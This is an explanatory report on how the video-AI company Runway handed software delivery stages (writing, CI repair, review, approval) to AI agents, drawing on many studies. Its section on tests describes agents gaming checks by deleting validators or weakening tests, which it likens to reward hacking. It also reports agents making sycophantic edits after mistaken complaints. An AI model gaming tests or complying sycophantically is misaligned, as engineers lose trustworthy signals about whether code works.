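# Runway's AI-run software delivery line

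## What did Runway report, and what does a reader need to know first?

Runway is a New York company that builds AI models for generating video, along with "world models" that simulate physical surroundings. It was founded in 2018 and has between 101 and 250 employees, according to *Runway*, a profile by Endeavor, a network that supports entrepreneurs. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, doubled in five months to about $200 million in September 2026, according to newmoney's *Αναστάσης Γερμανίδης (Runway)*. A separate company, also called Runway, sells software for managing mobile app releases. The mobile security firm Guardsquare (2026) announced in November that it had bought that company.

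On 20 November 2026, the video company Runway published *Building a Software Factory* by Alejandro Alvarez, a member of its technical staff. Alvarez's central claim is that AI had made code quick to write without making software quick to deliver. People still had to read, approve and test each change, so the queue grew as the models wrote more code. Runway responded by giving the later jobs to AI agents as well, one at a time. Alvarez reports that by mid-November the median wait for a first approval had dropped from over two hours to about five minutes, and that engineers were undoing agent-approved changes no more often than human-approved ones.

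### One change, seven stations

Alvarez lists seven jobs between a task and production (the version of the product that customers use): write, pass CI, review, approve, QA, fix breaks, and run the line. Each job is a station, and the stations make up the delivery line. As a small example, suppose an app shows "Unknown error" when a user uploads a file that is too large, and an engineer wants the message to state the size limit.

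Somebody first has to find the error message in the codebase (the product's source files) and change it. In 2026 a coding agent often does this. A coding agent is an AI model that works through a software task by itself, reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the results. The new wording goes into a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that has to pass checks and be approved before it reaches customers. Anyone who opens the pull request sees the diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes. For an error message, that might be three or four lines.

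Continuous integration, or CI, is the set of automatic tests and checks that run on every pull request. Some run parts of the program and compare the results with what the engineers expect, while others, called lint checks, look for breaches of the team's coding rules. If an old test still checks for the words "Unknown error", it will now fail and must be corrected before all the checks run again. Some failures are unrelated to the change, such as those from a "flaky" test, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. If a colleague has meanwhile edited the same lines, the two versions conflict and somebody must reconcile them. A pull request that passes all its checks is "green".

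Engineers often use "review" for everything that happens next, but Alvarez separates review from approval, and much of Runway's account depends on the difference. Review means reading the change and asking for fixes. A reviewer might notice that the new error message gives the limit in megabytes while the rest of the app uses gigabytes. Approval is the sign-off that allows the change to merge into main, the shared version of the code from which the company releases its product. One person can do both in one sitting, or can approve a change without reviewing much of it. Some parts of a codebase, such as the code that controls how users log in at Runway, also have a code owner, who must approve every change there. A change to an error message would rarely need a code owner's approval.

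QA (quality assurance) means checking that the running product behaves as it should. To check the error message, a tester would upload a file that is too large and look at the screen. CI covers only what somebody has thought to write a test for, so a message that is correct in the code but runs off the edge of a phone display could easily pass.

A change can pass all these steps and still break main. For example, another team's program might look for the exact words "Unknown error" and stop working when they vanish. The engineers can then revert the change, which means undoing it, or "fix forward", which means leaving it in place and repairing the damage with another change. The remaining job on Alvarez's list, running the line, applies to the whole sequence, because someone or something has to keep work moving from each station to the next.

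At the start of 2026, an engineer at Runway carried each change from one station to the next. Agents helped write the code, but a person picked the task, prompted the agent, opened the pull request and waited for CI. When a check failed, the engineer passed the problem back to the agent and waited again. The engineer then had to find a colleague willing to stop their own work and read the change, which Alvarez describes as the slowest stop on the line. After the merge, whoever first noticed that main had broken had to find the cause and deal with it, and people did the QA by hand. An agent might therefore have corrected the error message in minutes and saved the company very little time, because it sped up only one of the seven stations. It could even add to the load, since an engineer had to carry every extra change it produced.

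### Handing over one station at a time

Runway automated jobs on the line one at a time. It chose a job, built a service in which agents did it, judged the result, and then looked for where work had begun to pile up instead. Alvarez describes each handover in the same order: the problem, what Runway built, how it knew the service worked, and where the bottleneck moved.

Speeding up one stage of delivery can move the bottleneck to the next. If agents get forty pull requests a day to pass CI and engineers can review twenty-five, fifteen more join the queue every day. A faster coding agent would make the queue grow faster without getting any more changes to customers. If an AI reviewer (an agent that reads pull requests and comments on them) then clears all forty, the queue moves to whoever has to approve them. Alvarez describes roughly this sequence at Runway. The company first tackled writing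 code and passing CI together, using cloud agents, which are coding agents that run on a company's servers rather than an engineer's own machine. Finished pull requests then arrived faster than people could read them, so Runway worked on review next. After that, changes that had been through AI review sat for hours until a person clicked "approve", so Runway turned to approval.

Alvarez writes that Runway also decided how it would judge each handover before it looked at the results. That was sensible, because a measure picked beforehand can show that a change failed. A software company records hundreds of figures about its own work, and some will improve after almost any change, so a team that picks its measure afterwards can nearly always find a success. For approval, the natural measure was how often people disagreed with the AI reviewer. Runway first had the AI give its verdict alongside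 human approvers and counted their objections, and only later let its approval stand alone.

It is harder to judge how demanding these tests were. For writing and review, Alvarez gives the figures Runway reached, but not the figures that would have made it stop or the date the criteria were written down. Committing to criteria in advance is still better than choosing the measure afterwards, but a reader has to take Runway's commitment on trust.

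### Where the idea came from

Alvarez names two outside works, one as an inspiration and one as a parallel. The inspiration is *How to be more ambitious* (2026), an essay by Felix Rieseberg, an engineer at Anthropic who works on its AI model Claude. People who build AI often complain that users are not ambitious enough with it, and Rieseberg tries to turn that complaint into usable advice. He distinguishes four kinds of ambition. Speed is doing the same work in less time. Depth is doing a task as a leading expert would, with the expert's tools and methods. Range is drawing on fields that the task does not obviously call for. Altitude, the kind most relevant to Runway, is giving the model the outcome one wants rather than a single task that one guesses will lead to it.

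Rieseberg's own example of altitude comes from software. At the beginning of 2025 he was asking Claude to fix individual crashes, and eventually he asked it to keep the apps free of crashes altogether. Much of the work of moving to the broader goal went into setting up tools and access for Claude. Claude needed a way to fetch crash reports, a way to tell which version of the code each report came from, and access to Windows, macOS and Linux computers on which to reproduce a crash and confirm the repair.

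He applies the same reasoning to preparing slides for a quarterly business review. A user with modest aims has the model fill in the template. A more ambitious user supplies all the company's data and asks what changed, why, and what to do about it, or asks for the three most urgent decisions with arguments on each side. The most ambitious user explains that the review is meant to catch problems early and move money and people to the right places, then asks for a better way to do that. The model then has to show from the company's history that its replacement would have caught problems sooner, and the replacement runs alongside the old review for a quarter. Runway's trial similarly ran AI approval alongside human approval.

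Rieseberg also admits that altitude suits creative work less well, and that telling Claude to go and make money does not work for most businesses. His evidence is personal experience with a product he helps to build, so the essay is better read as advice than as a finding about what agents can do.

According to Alvarez, Rieseberg's essay prompted Runway to stop asking agents for better changes and start testing whether they could take over each stage of delivery. The dates only partly fit this account. Rieseberg published the essay on 13 October 2026, but Runway's cloud agents had been producing merged pull requests since June, and its AI reviewer had been working since August. The essay cannot have prompted those handovers, although Runway may well have met its general message earlier, since Rieseberg says that he and others had been repeating it for some time. The essay's publication does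 coincide with a change to approval in mid-October, when Runway began letting changes merge without human sign-off.

OpenAI's article "Harness engineering" describes a similar shift on a product that began as an empty repository (the store that holds a codebase and its history). The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026), defines a harness as everything around an agent that makes it useful and safe to run: the closed environment it works in, the tools it can reach, the memory that survives between runs, and the checks that determine when a job is done. Runway had to fit its harness to existing code that customers already relied on. Osmani considers this harder because an old system has more in it for an agent to misunderstand or damage.

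### What "software factory" means

Osmani traces the phrase "software factory", which appears in Alvarez's title, to Bob Bemer's 1968 paper "The economics of program production". According to AI Engineer's *Software Factories*, Hitachi set up a software factory as a separate organisation in 1969, when its work on railway-reservation and banking systems was expanding. The aim in that period was to standardise production so that programs depended less on individual craft. The American firm System Development Corporation started a factory based on standard procedures in 1976 but had let it lapse by 1978, after trouble with uneven incoming work, customers' incompatible hardware, resistant managers and too little continuing investment in tools. In 2004 Jack Greenfield and Keith Short used the name for a way of producing programs from formal models of a particular field of business. MITRE's *Software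 Factory* uses it for a shared set of cloud tools that build and test code automatically every day. In the 2026 sense, a software factory is a system in which agents carry changes from request to production through automated checks, while people set the goals and limits.

Opinions differ on how closely those people should watch. Osmani calls a factory "dark" when it ships code that only machines have checked and no human has read. The name comes from robot-run plants that need no lighting. In a "light" factory, a person reads the code before it ships, and people spend more time on the design before an agent starts. In February 2026, the access-management company StrongDM described a dark factory that used simulated user scenarios in place of human code review. AI Engineer treats unattended delivery as a possible goal, not part of the definition.

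The line between the two can blur in practice. In *We have a Slopware Factory*, an engineer at Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, describes asking an in-house agent over the chat program Slack to delete an abandoned experiment. The engineer didn't say where the code was, so the agent worked that out from earlier conversations, then opened a pull request. The engineer glanced at it, clicked "approve" and left CI to catch any mistakes. A person formally approved the change, but by the engineer's own account it got almost no review. The job cost $1.32 and took five minutes of the engineer's time.

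Runway's line is partly dark. A separate agent rates each pull request as low, medium or high risk. Low-risk changes can merge on an AI approval alone, while high-risk ones go to a person. Osmani would accept some of that, since he thinks automation is safe where a check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fool. But he also thinks that writing, testing and scanning code are now easy to expand, and that review is the one part that remains hard to expand, because it consists of judgment. Runway has begun to automate review too. Whether the agents' judgment matches the engineers' depends partly on how carefully the engineers were reading before, and the Sentry example suggests they may not have read small changes very carefully.

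## How does an agent take a task to a change that passes its tests?

Alvarez says the problem behind the first handover is that an agent might save a Runway engineer an hour of typing by writing a change, then leave an afternoon of cleaning up flaky tests, lint failures, merge conflicts and review comments. Runway therefore built an internal service that keeps a cloud agent on each pull request until its checks pass.

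### From a task to a green pull request

An engineer gives the service a task and approves a plan before the agent writes any code. For the upload error described earlier, the plan might be to change the message in one file, take the size limit from the app's settings and update one test. If paying customers have a higher limit, the engineer can point that out while the correction takes only one sentence.

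The agent then writes the change and opens the pull request, which triggers CI. The checks can fail because of configuration errors, problems with outside libraries, drift in the machines that run the tests, coding style violations or failing tests, according to *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair such failures. Lint failures are usually the easiest to fix, because the log includes the rule, the file and the line. For example, if a team requires all user-facing text to be in one file for the translators, the agent moves its new sentence there and reruns the checks.

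Meanwhile, other people and agents keep merging their own changes into main. To keep up, the agent rebases, which means it reapplies its own commits (saved batches of edits) on top of the newest version of main. If a colleague has just moved all the upload messages to a different file, the edit no longer fits and the agent has to find where the message is now. CI must run again after the rebase, since a change that worked with an older version of main can fail with the newest one. The agent also answers review comments, and if it changes the code in response, the checks run again.

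Google's FlowAgent automates a narrower part of this job. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes how it starts automatically when a test fails on a proposed change. It analyses the change, writes a repair, runs it through safety filters and posts it for the developer to preview and apply. Runway's agent applies its own repair and continues. Google's approach lets the developer reject a bad repair before it enters the codebase, but the change has to wait until the developer is free.

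Shrivu agrees with Runway in *Designing Software for Software Factories*, an engineer's account of building such a system at an enterprise software company. Shrivu arranges tests in tiers, from linting and tests of small pieces of code up to tests that click buttons in the real product, and has the agent run each tier after passing the one before. In Shrivu's experience, requiring a person to start any of these tests destroys the speed that made the agent worth having.

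### Flaky test or real fault?

Deciding what a failed test means takes more judgment than the other repairs. Because a failure may only be flaky, companies commonly rerun a failed test and accept a single pass, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026). *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 500 hours of computing a day for such reruns on the main branch of a single SAP database product.

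It can also hide real faults. Suppose the agent changes the app to request the size limit from the server before showing the upload message. One CI test opens the app in a browser, uploads a file that is too large and waits five seconds for the message. The test fails. Perhaps the test machine was slow, in which case the test is flaky and the change is fine. Perhaps the test still checks for the words "Unknown error" and needs updating. Or perhaps the new request sometimes takes longer than five seconds, so some users will see an empty box while they wait.

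The log shows which words the test was waiting for, so the agent can quickly check whether the test is out of date. Suppose the test is current, and it passes when the agent reruns it on the same code. By the standard definition the test is now flaky, since it has both failed and passed on one version of the code. But a slow request to the server would produce the same pattern. If a fault in the agent's change makes the test fail 30% of the time, and CI allows two reruns, all three runs will fail with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. Reruns alone would therefore let the faulty change pass about 97% of the time.

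A better check is to run the same test on main, without the agent's change. If it passes all 20 runs there but fails six out of 20 with the change, the change almost certainly caused the failures. A test that failed 30% of the time on main would have less than a one in a thousand chance of passing 20 times in a row. Rarer faults need many more runs. If a test fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a test that fails 1% of the time, that chance is 18% with 20 runs and 99.3% with the 500 runs that Gültekin and colleagues used.

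The other tests in the run can also help identify the cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of flaky tests fail in clusters, with an average of 13.5 tests in each. If a dozen tests unrelated to uploads fail alongside the upload test, a network problem is a more likely cause than the new message.

An agent often can't tell why a test failed from the code and the log alone. Gültekin and colleagues collected 86 tests of whole applications that had both passed and failed on the same commit, and from the test code and CI logs they could find a cause for only 36. One of these tests, on a cryptocurrency trading site, failed 44 times and passed three times on one commit because the live price data it was waiting for arrived too slowly. An agent that took the 44 failures as proof of a bug could have spent a long time repairing code that worked.

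Agents may also be adding to the problem. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) scanned tests in open-source projects for patterns that tend to cause flakiness, such as random values and reading or writing files. On average, the scan flagged about 44% of agents' tests and 30% of people's. Many flagged tests will never prove flaky, but a company whose agents write most of its new tests should still expect more false alarms from flaky tests to sort out.

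### How many changes the agents delivered

Across seven repositories, Runway merged two agent-driven pull requests in June, 592 in September and 3,130 in October. Alvarez projects about 3,200 for November, based on the month's daily average so far. Agents' share of all merges rose from 0.1% in June to 38% in October, then fell to 30% in the first part of November. Alvarez says the service reached 38% in its third month, which would mean it launched around August and suggests the two June merges were trials.

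Agents' share of merges fell in November because other merges grew while the agent count held steady. Dividing the counts by the shares gives roughly 8,200 total merges in October and 10,700 in November. Some of the other merges were probably agents' work too. Alvarez calls the agent count a floor because Runway counts only the pull requests it can attribute to an agent. If an engineer runs a coding agent on a laptop and opens the pull request under their own name, it may be counted as human work.

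The floor measures how often agents took part, but gives little indication of how much they did alone. Alvarez reports that in a sample of 100 agent pull requests merged in the first half of November, 78 contained no commits from a person. If Runway drew the sample at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 85%. Applying the 78% to November's 30% share suggests that a little under a quarter of all merged pull requests contained only commits that Runway could trace to an agent.

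That is a lot of work for a service a few months old, but a pull request with no human commits can still involve considerable human effort. A person approved the plan, and may have sent it back first. A person may also have written eight comments on the pull request, each spelling out a correction, and it would still be among the 78 as long as the agent made the edits. Reading the code and writing those comments could take longer than typing the fix.

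The sample also covers only pull requests that Runway merged. Suppose engineers gave the agents 200 tasks, abandoned 100 and merged the other 100, 78 of them without human commits. The agents would have finished 39% of their tasks without a person editing the code, but the sample would still show 78%. Shrivu separately counts "off-ramps", the requests that the system gives up on and hands back to people. A count of off-ramps would let readers convert Runway's 78% into a success rate. Knowing which tasks the agents received would also help, because engineers who choose what to delegate will tend to start with the easy ones.

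### Green code that does not work

For a new change, the tests that matter most may not exist yet, or the agent may have written them itself. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. One patch for a security bug corrects the faulty logic. Another raises an error whenever the input looks unusual, which stops the crash but also breaks requests that PHP should handle. Both patches pass all of PHP's existing tests. Only the test that PHP's maintainers wrote for their own fix distinguishes them.

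In a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs, the newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only about 61%. So roughly a third of the patches that stopped the crash did not do what the maintainers intended, and anyone relying on the crash test alone would have closed those bugs as solved.

Failing results can mislead as well. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from the same study in which an agent fixed the bug correctly and added its own test. The maintainers had edited the same test file, and their changes could not be applied on top of the agent's, so the grading program recorded a failure. OpenAI has also warned that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every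 valid solution.

An agent can write many tests that do little to check its change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents wrote to speed up open-source programs and that maintainers accepted. Most of the tests that came with these changes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show that the change had done anything. Nine of the 30 merged changes brought no significant gain or made the program slower. A simple safeguard is to run the agent's new test on the code as it was before the change and reject the test if it passes. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, use this check when grading coding agents.

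An agent may also pass its tests by weakening them. Shrivu compares a set of tests to the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns to raise a score. The agent keeps adjusting its work until the score is as high as it can get. This is efficient when the score captures what the engineers want, but when it doesn't, the agent may find an easier way to raise it.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found some agents doing this while repairing breaches of coding rules, a task close to clearing lint failures. Of 851 repairs, 21 removed the violation by removing behaviour that the pull request was supposed to add. In some of these, the agent deleted a validator, which is code that checks incoming data, without replacing it. An automatic check for the violation alone would have passed all 21. Another 50 repairs did not compile into a working program. The 21 removals came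 from just two pull requests, so the behaviour was rare and depended on the task.

Evidence from ordinary development is more reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026) compared pull requests written with agents' help to those written by people alone. Among requests of the same size in a typical repository, about nine more in every 100 included tests when agents helped. Agent-supported requests also changed or deleted existing tests less often. Agents in that study were therefore not deleting tests on a large scale to get their changes to pass. They mostly added new tests, which leaves open whether those tests check anything.

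Sometimes an agent should leave a pull request with a failing test. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents received programming problems with a faulty test and an instruction not to alter or bypass tests. An honest agent either solved the problem and let the faulty test fail, or stopped and reported it. A service that keeps an agent working until all checks pass needs to allow similar outcomes, since otherwise an agent facing a faulty test can finish only by doing something wrong.

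### Working code that maintainers would refuse

Maintainers may reject a change even if it passes its tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged years before, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written pull requests, so METR scaled the agents' results to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests. Some of those rejected had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some failed to solve the original problem.

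METR's figure probably overstates the problem at Runway. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had a single attempt. Runway's agents get comments and try again, as a human contributor would. METR says better prompting and feedback could resolve many of the objections.

Newer models still fall well short when maintainers set the standard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, grades agents against criteria that maintainers wrote for their own projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A change gets zero if it fails any essential criterion and otherwise earns points for each criterion it meets, so these scores are not the percentages of changes that a maintainer would merge. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, chose demanding tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to how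 agents do on routine work.

When only tests judge the work, agents can appear to solve nearly every task. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* gave agents 65 tasks from the data company's merged pull requests and graded the results with hidden tests. The best agent, one of Snowflake's own, solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. These tasks differ from Cognition's, so the gap between the two results does not measure how much maintainers' review adds to tests. METR's study measures this by applying both standards to the same changes.

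A task from the first FrontierCode shows what a maintainer can object to in code that works. Lu and colleagues asked agents to send every warning in a program through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. Users would see the same text, but a later change to the function, such as saving warnings to a file, would apply only to the first line of each long warning. The maintainer had made sending the whole warning through the function an essential criterion, so the agent's code failed.

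Agents also tend to change more than they need to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counted 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that had resolved their tasks. A simulated automatic clean-up that relied on the agents' own tests left 617 of these edits in place because the tests depended on them. Unneeded edits don't stop a pull request from passing its tests, but they give reviewers more to read.

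## Why did review become the bottleneck, and how did an AI reviewer take it over?

Once agents could get a change to pass its automated checks by themselves, human review became the slow part of delivery at Runway. Alvarez reports that in the company's core API repository, the share of human reviews that went to agent-written code more than tripled over the summer of 2026, to about one in five. The number of pull requests waiting for a person's approval doubled.

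If agents' code went from a fifteenth of all reviews to a fifth, and engineers reviewed as much other code as before, the total number of reviews rose by only about a sixth. That increase can still double a queue if the reviewers were already busy.

### How a little more work makes a much longer queue

John Little proved in 1961 that the average number of items in a queue equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays there (*Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, 2026). This is Little's law, L = λW. If 20 pull requests arrive each day and each takes two days to get approved, about 40 will be open at any moment.

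By the same law, a queue could double in length because each change waited twice as long, or because twice as many changes arrived and each waited as long as before. Runway's figure doesn't show which of these happened.

How long a change waits depends mostly on how close the reviewers are to their limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard queueing model to work that AI drafts and people check. In its simplest version, changes arrive at random, one team reviews them in turn, and the spread of review times is about equal to their average. The average time from arrival to the end of review is 1 ÷ (review capacity − arrival rate).

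Suppose the team can review 25 changes a day. If 18 arrive each day, each takes a seventh of a working day to get through review, a little over an hour, and by Little's law between two and three are open on average. If 21 arrive, each takes a quarter of a day and about five are open, twice as many. If 24 arrive, each takes a whole day and 24 are open. The last three arrivals lengthen the queue far more than the three before them because the team has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy morning. Losing a reviewer to a holiday has the same effect as extra arrivals.

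When more than 25 changes arrive a day, the review queue keeps growing. If 30 arrive and the team reviews 25, the backlog grows by five a day. After 20 working days, 100 changes are waiting, and a new one has four days of reviews ahead of it. After 40 working days, the wait is eight days.

Repeat reviews make the limit easier to reach. Alvarez notes that each finding from a review bot sends the change back for another round. If 21 new changes arrive daily and a quarter of all reviews lead to another one, the team has to do 21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 reviews a day. It could have handled the 21 new changes, but not all 28 reviews. Larger changes have a similar effect because they take longer to read. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly passed 20 files and 1,000 lines.

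Speeding up one station can increase deliveries less than expected, because a line delivers no faster than its slowest station. In the earlier example, the line produces 40 green changes a day and engineers can review 25. If approvers can sign off 30 and an AI reviewer raises review capacity fourfold, to 100, deliveries rise by only a fifth, from 25 to 30 a day, and ten changes a day start to pile up waiting for approval.

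An overloaded team can also shorten its queue by reading less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for overloaded reviewers to let more changes through unchecked and spend less effort on the rest, because time spent on one change delays all the others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

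### From a review bot to an AI reviewer

Runway already had a review bot from another company. According to Alvarez, it lacked context, so engineers learned to skim its comments and still read every change themselves. The bot therefore did not increase the team's capacity.

Developers elsewhere also reject or ignore many AI review comments. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool. Some of the rejected comments were wrong, while others were redundant, out of scope or contrary to the developer's intent. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues read 470 discussions of AI comments that developers had left unresolved in open-source projects for *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). The two most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect and that the author had designed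 the code that way on purpose. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't easily tell when a design choice is deliberate.

Missing context also makes bugs harder to catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on past changes with known bugs. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or running the program.

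Runway's AI reviewer has the same context as the agents that write the code, including the plan, the diff and the surrounding code. The author is usually another agent, and the two pass the change back and forth until the reviewer has no more objections.

The upload error from earlier shows how such an exchange might go. The approved plan is for the message to state the user's size limit, and it mentions that paying customers have a higher one. The coding agent writes a message that takes the limit from the app's default settings. All the tests pass, and the diff looks fine by itself. But the AI reviewer also has the plan and the nearby function that blocks large files, and that function looks up each account's limit. The reviewer comments that a customer with a 5 GB allowance would see the limit for free accounts. The coding agent switches to the account's limit and adds a test for a paying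 customer, and CI runs again.

On the second pass, the reviewer finds that the account function returns bytes, so the customer would see the limit as 5368709120. The coding agent puts the number through the app's existing formatting function. On the third pass, the reviewer suggests that the message also offer to compress the file. The coding agent makes no change and replies that this is outside the plan, and the reviewer closes the thread. The change is now clean and goes to a person for approval. The AI reviewer has saved that person two rounds of comments, each of which could have kept the change in the queue for hours.

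The number of pull requests that Runway's AI reviewed each week rose from 234 to 3,177 between 10 August and 9 November, partly because Runway added two repositories in October. In the core API repository, 84% of the AI's comment threads in September ended with the thread resolved or the code changed. By early November, the share had reached 93%.

Runway also rebuilt the reviewer in late September, and by November the average review cost 30% of what it had in mid-September. But weekly review volume grew more than thirteenfold, so the weekly bill roughly quadrupled, assuming that August's reviews cost as much as September's and that the other repositories had the same saving as the core API repository.

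### What the 93% figure measures

All three threads in the upload example would count towards the 93%. Two led to a change, and the third was resolved even though its suggestion was bad. The figure therefore includes both comments that improved the code and comments that the author persuaded the reviewer to drop.

It also includes bad suggestions that the author simply followed, a particular risk when the author is an agent. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had simulated users complain about correct code. In one set of coding tasks, four of Google's Gemini models made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of these mistaken complaints. The newest, Gemini 4.0 Argon, did so 58% of the time. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) calls this tendency over-compliance, where each edit can look plausible but the agent keeps changing code that needed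 no change.

A rough calculation shows that a mediocre reviewer, paired with coding agents that often act on mistaken comments, could have produced Runway's results. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 150 comments from AI review tools and found that 60.7% identified real issues. If Runway's reviewer were no better than that, and its coding agents acted on every correct comment and 58% of the mistaken ones, 84% of comments would lead to a change. If the agents acted on 80% of the mistaken ones, 92% would. Runway reported 84% and 93%. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show how good Runway's reviewer is.

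The real position may be better, because Bui's simulated users mostly objected without naming a failing case, whereas a review comment normally points to a line and gives a reason that the coding agent can check. Many unnecessary edits are also harmless. On those tasks, mistaken complaints led the agent to break working behaviour only 5% and 8% of the time in the two models for which Bui reports a rate.

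When people write the code, whether they act on a review comment is some evidence of the comment's quality. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 review tools and found that those whose suggestions developers acted on more often tended to get better marks from experts, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But their standard analysis leaves out pull requests opened by bots. Runway could make its own figure more informative by counting only the comments on changes that people wrote. For comparison, about 71% of the 54,713 AI comments that Cynthia and colleagues collected from open-source projects were resolved.

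The rise from 84% to 93% may mean that the comments improved. It may also reflect a change in who received them. Agents drove far more of Runway's merged changes in October than in September, so more of the comments probably went to authors that tend to comply.

No version of the figure counts the faults that the reviewer missed. If a change has five bugs and the reviewer finds only one, it still scores 100% on that change as long as the author fixes that bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's review tool Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. AI judges rated 78% of the tool's comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects.

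### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

The best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested found about a third of the known defects. Those systems ran on models up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, and some reviewed the diff in a single pass.

Newer models with access to the whole repository do much better. Yang and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Half came from comments that human reviewers had made before a merge. People discovered the other half only after the merge, and the researchers traced those back to the changes that had introduced them. Each AI reviewer got the repository as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. Claude Opus 5 included the known bug in its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude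 Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so a company that replaced its reviewers with the model would lose about a fifth of what they used to catch. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. The test was designed so that people alone caught half of all the bugs; people and the AI together would have caught 82.1%. On this evidence, an AI reviewer catches more bugs than the human review these projects actually got, and using both catches more than using either alone.

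Runway's own code may be harder to review than open-source code. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 changes from two large private repositories, results were up to 25.5% lower. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Runway addresses this weakness by giving its reviewer the plan and the surrounding code, although Yang's reviewers could also search the repository and still did worse on company code. Reviewers were also less likely to find a bug in a large diff. The test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

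In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the kind of code change that a service like Runway's sends to review, written by an agent and already past its tests. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models 90 such patches for Django, a tool for building websites. Stricter tests and a manual check had shown that 55 of the patches were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong ones at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high.

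That probably makes the model look worse than it is. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may require something that wasn't in the original bug report, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. The remaining 23 are too few to establish that more effort helps. If we take the labels as they stand and assume that a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, a medium-effort review would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

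The false alarm rate depends heavily on whether one counts rejected patches or individual comments. Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at any effort setting, yet the experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues found no real issue in about 39% of individual comments. The instructions to Opus 5.5 allowed it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a fault that mattered, so a remark about style could not block anything. In a loop that runs until the reviewer has no more comments, even a trivial one can lead to another edit and another CI run. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that reviewers of hardware designs rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs, which is the opposite of the mistake reviewers make with Django patches.

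Review tools also trade one error for the other, since tools that comment more catch more issues, but developers ignore more of their comments. Zhang and colleagues followed commercial tools on the code-hosting site GitHub in March and April 2026. Developers acted on 75.5% of suggestions from Cubic, the most precise tool. CodeRabbit, which had the widest coverage, raised 49.9% of the issues that developers went on to fix. Martian, which runs this benchmark, does not sell any of the tools in it, but two of the researchers work for companies that do.

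Shen and colleagues' results show that a cheaper review can be worse or merely more efficient. A low-effort review by Opus 5.5 cost them about 4 cents and a medium-effort one 9 cents, and the cheaper review let through 11 more of the 55 wrong patches. But Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, came close to medium-effort Opus at high effort for under a cent. Runway's cost saving could be of either kind. Its resolution rate cannot distinguish them, because a reviewer that stops looking for difficult bugs will leave fewer comments, and authors may resolve just as large a share of them.

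Runway could check whether the saving reduced accuracy by running the old and rebuilt reviewers on the same set of its own past pull requests that introduced bugs. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build such a set as a private version of the test, by tracing each bug they have already fixed to the pull request that introduced it.

At this point in Runway's account, a person still had to approve each change and could catch what the AI reviewer missed. It is unclear how likely that was, since Alvarez describes the step mainly as a wait for someone to click "approve".

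## When can code merge without a person reading it?

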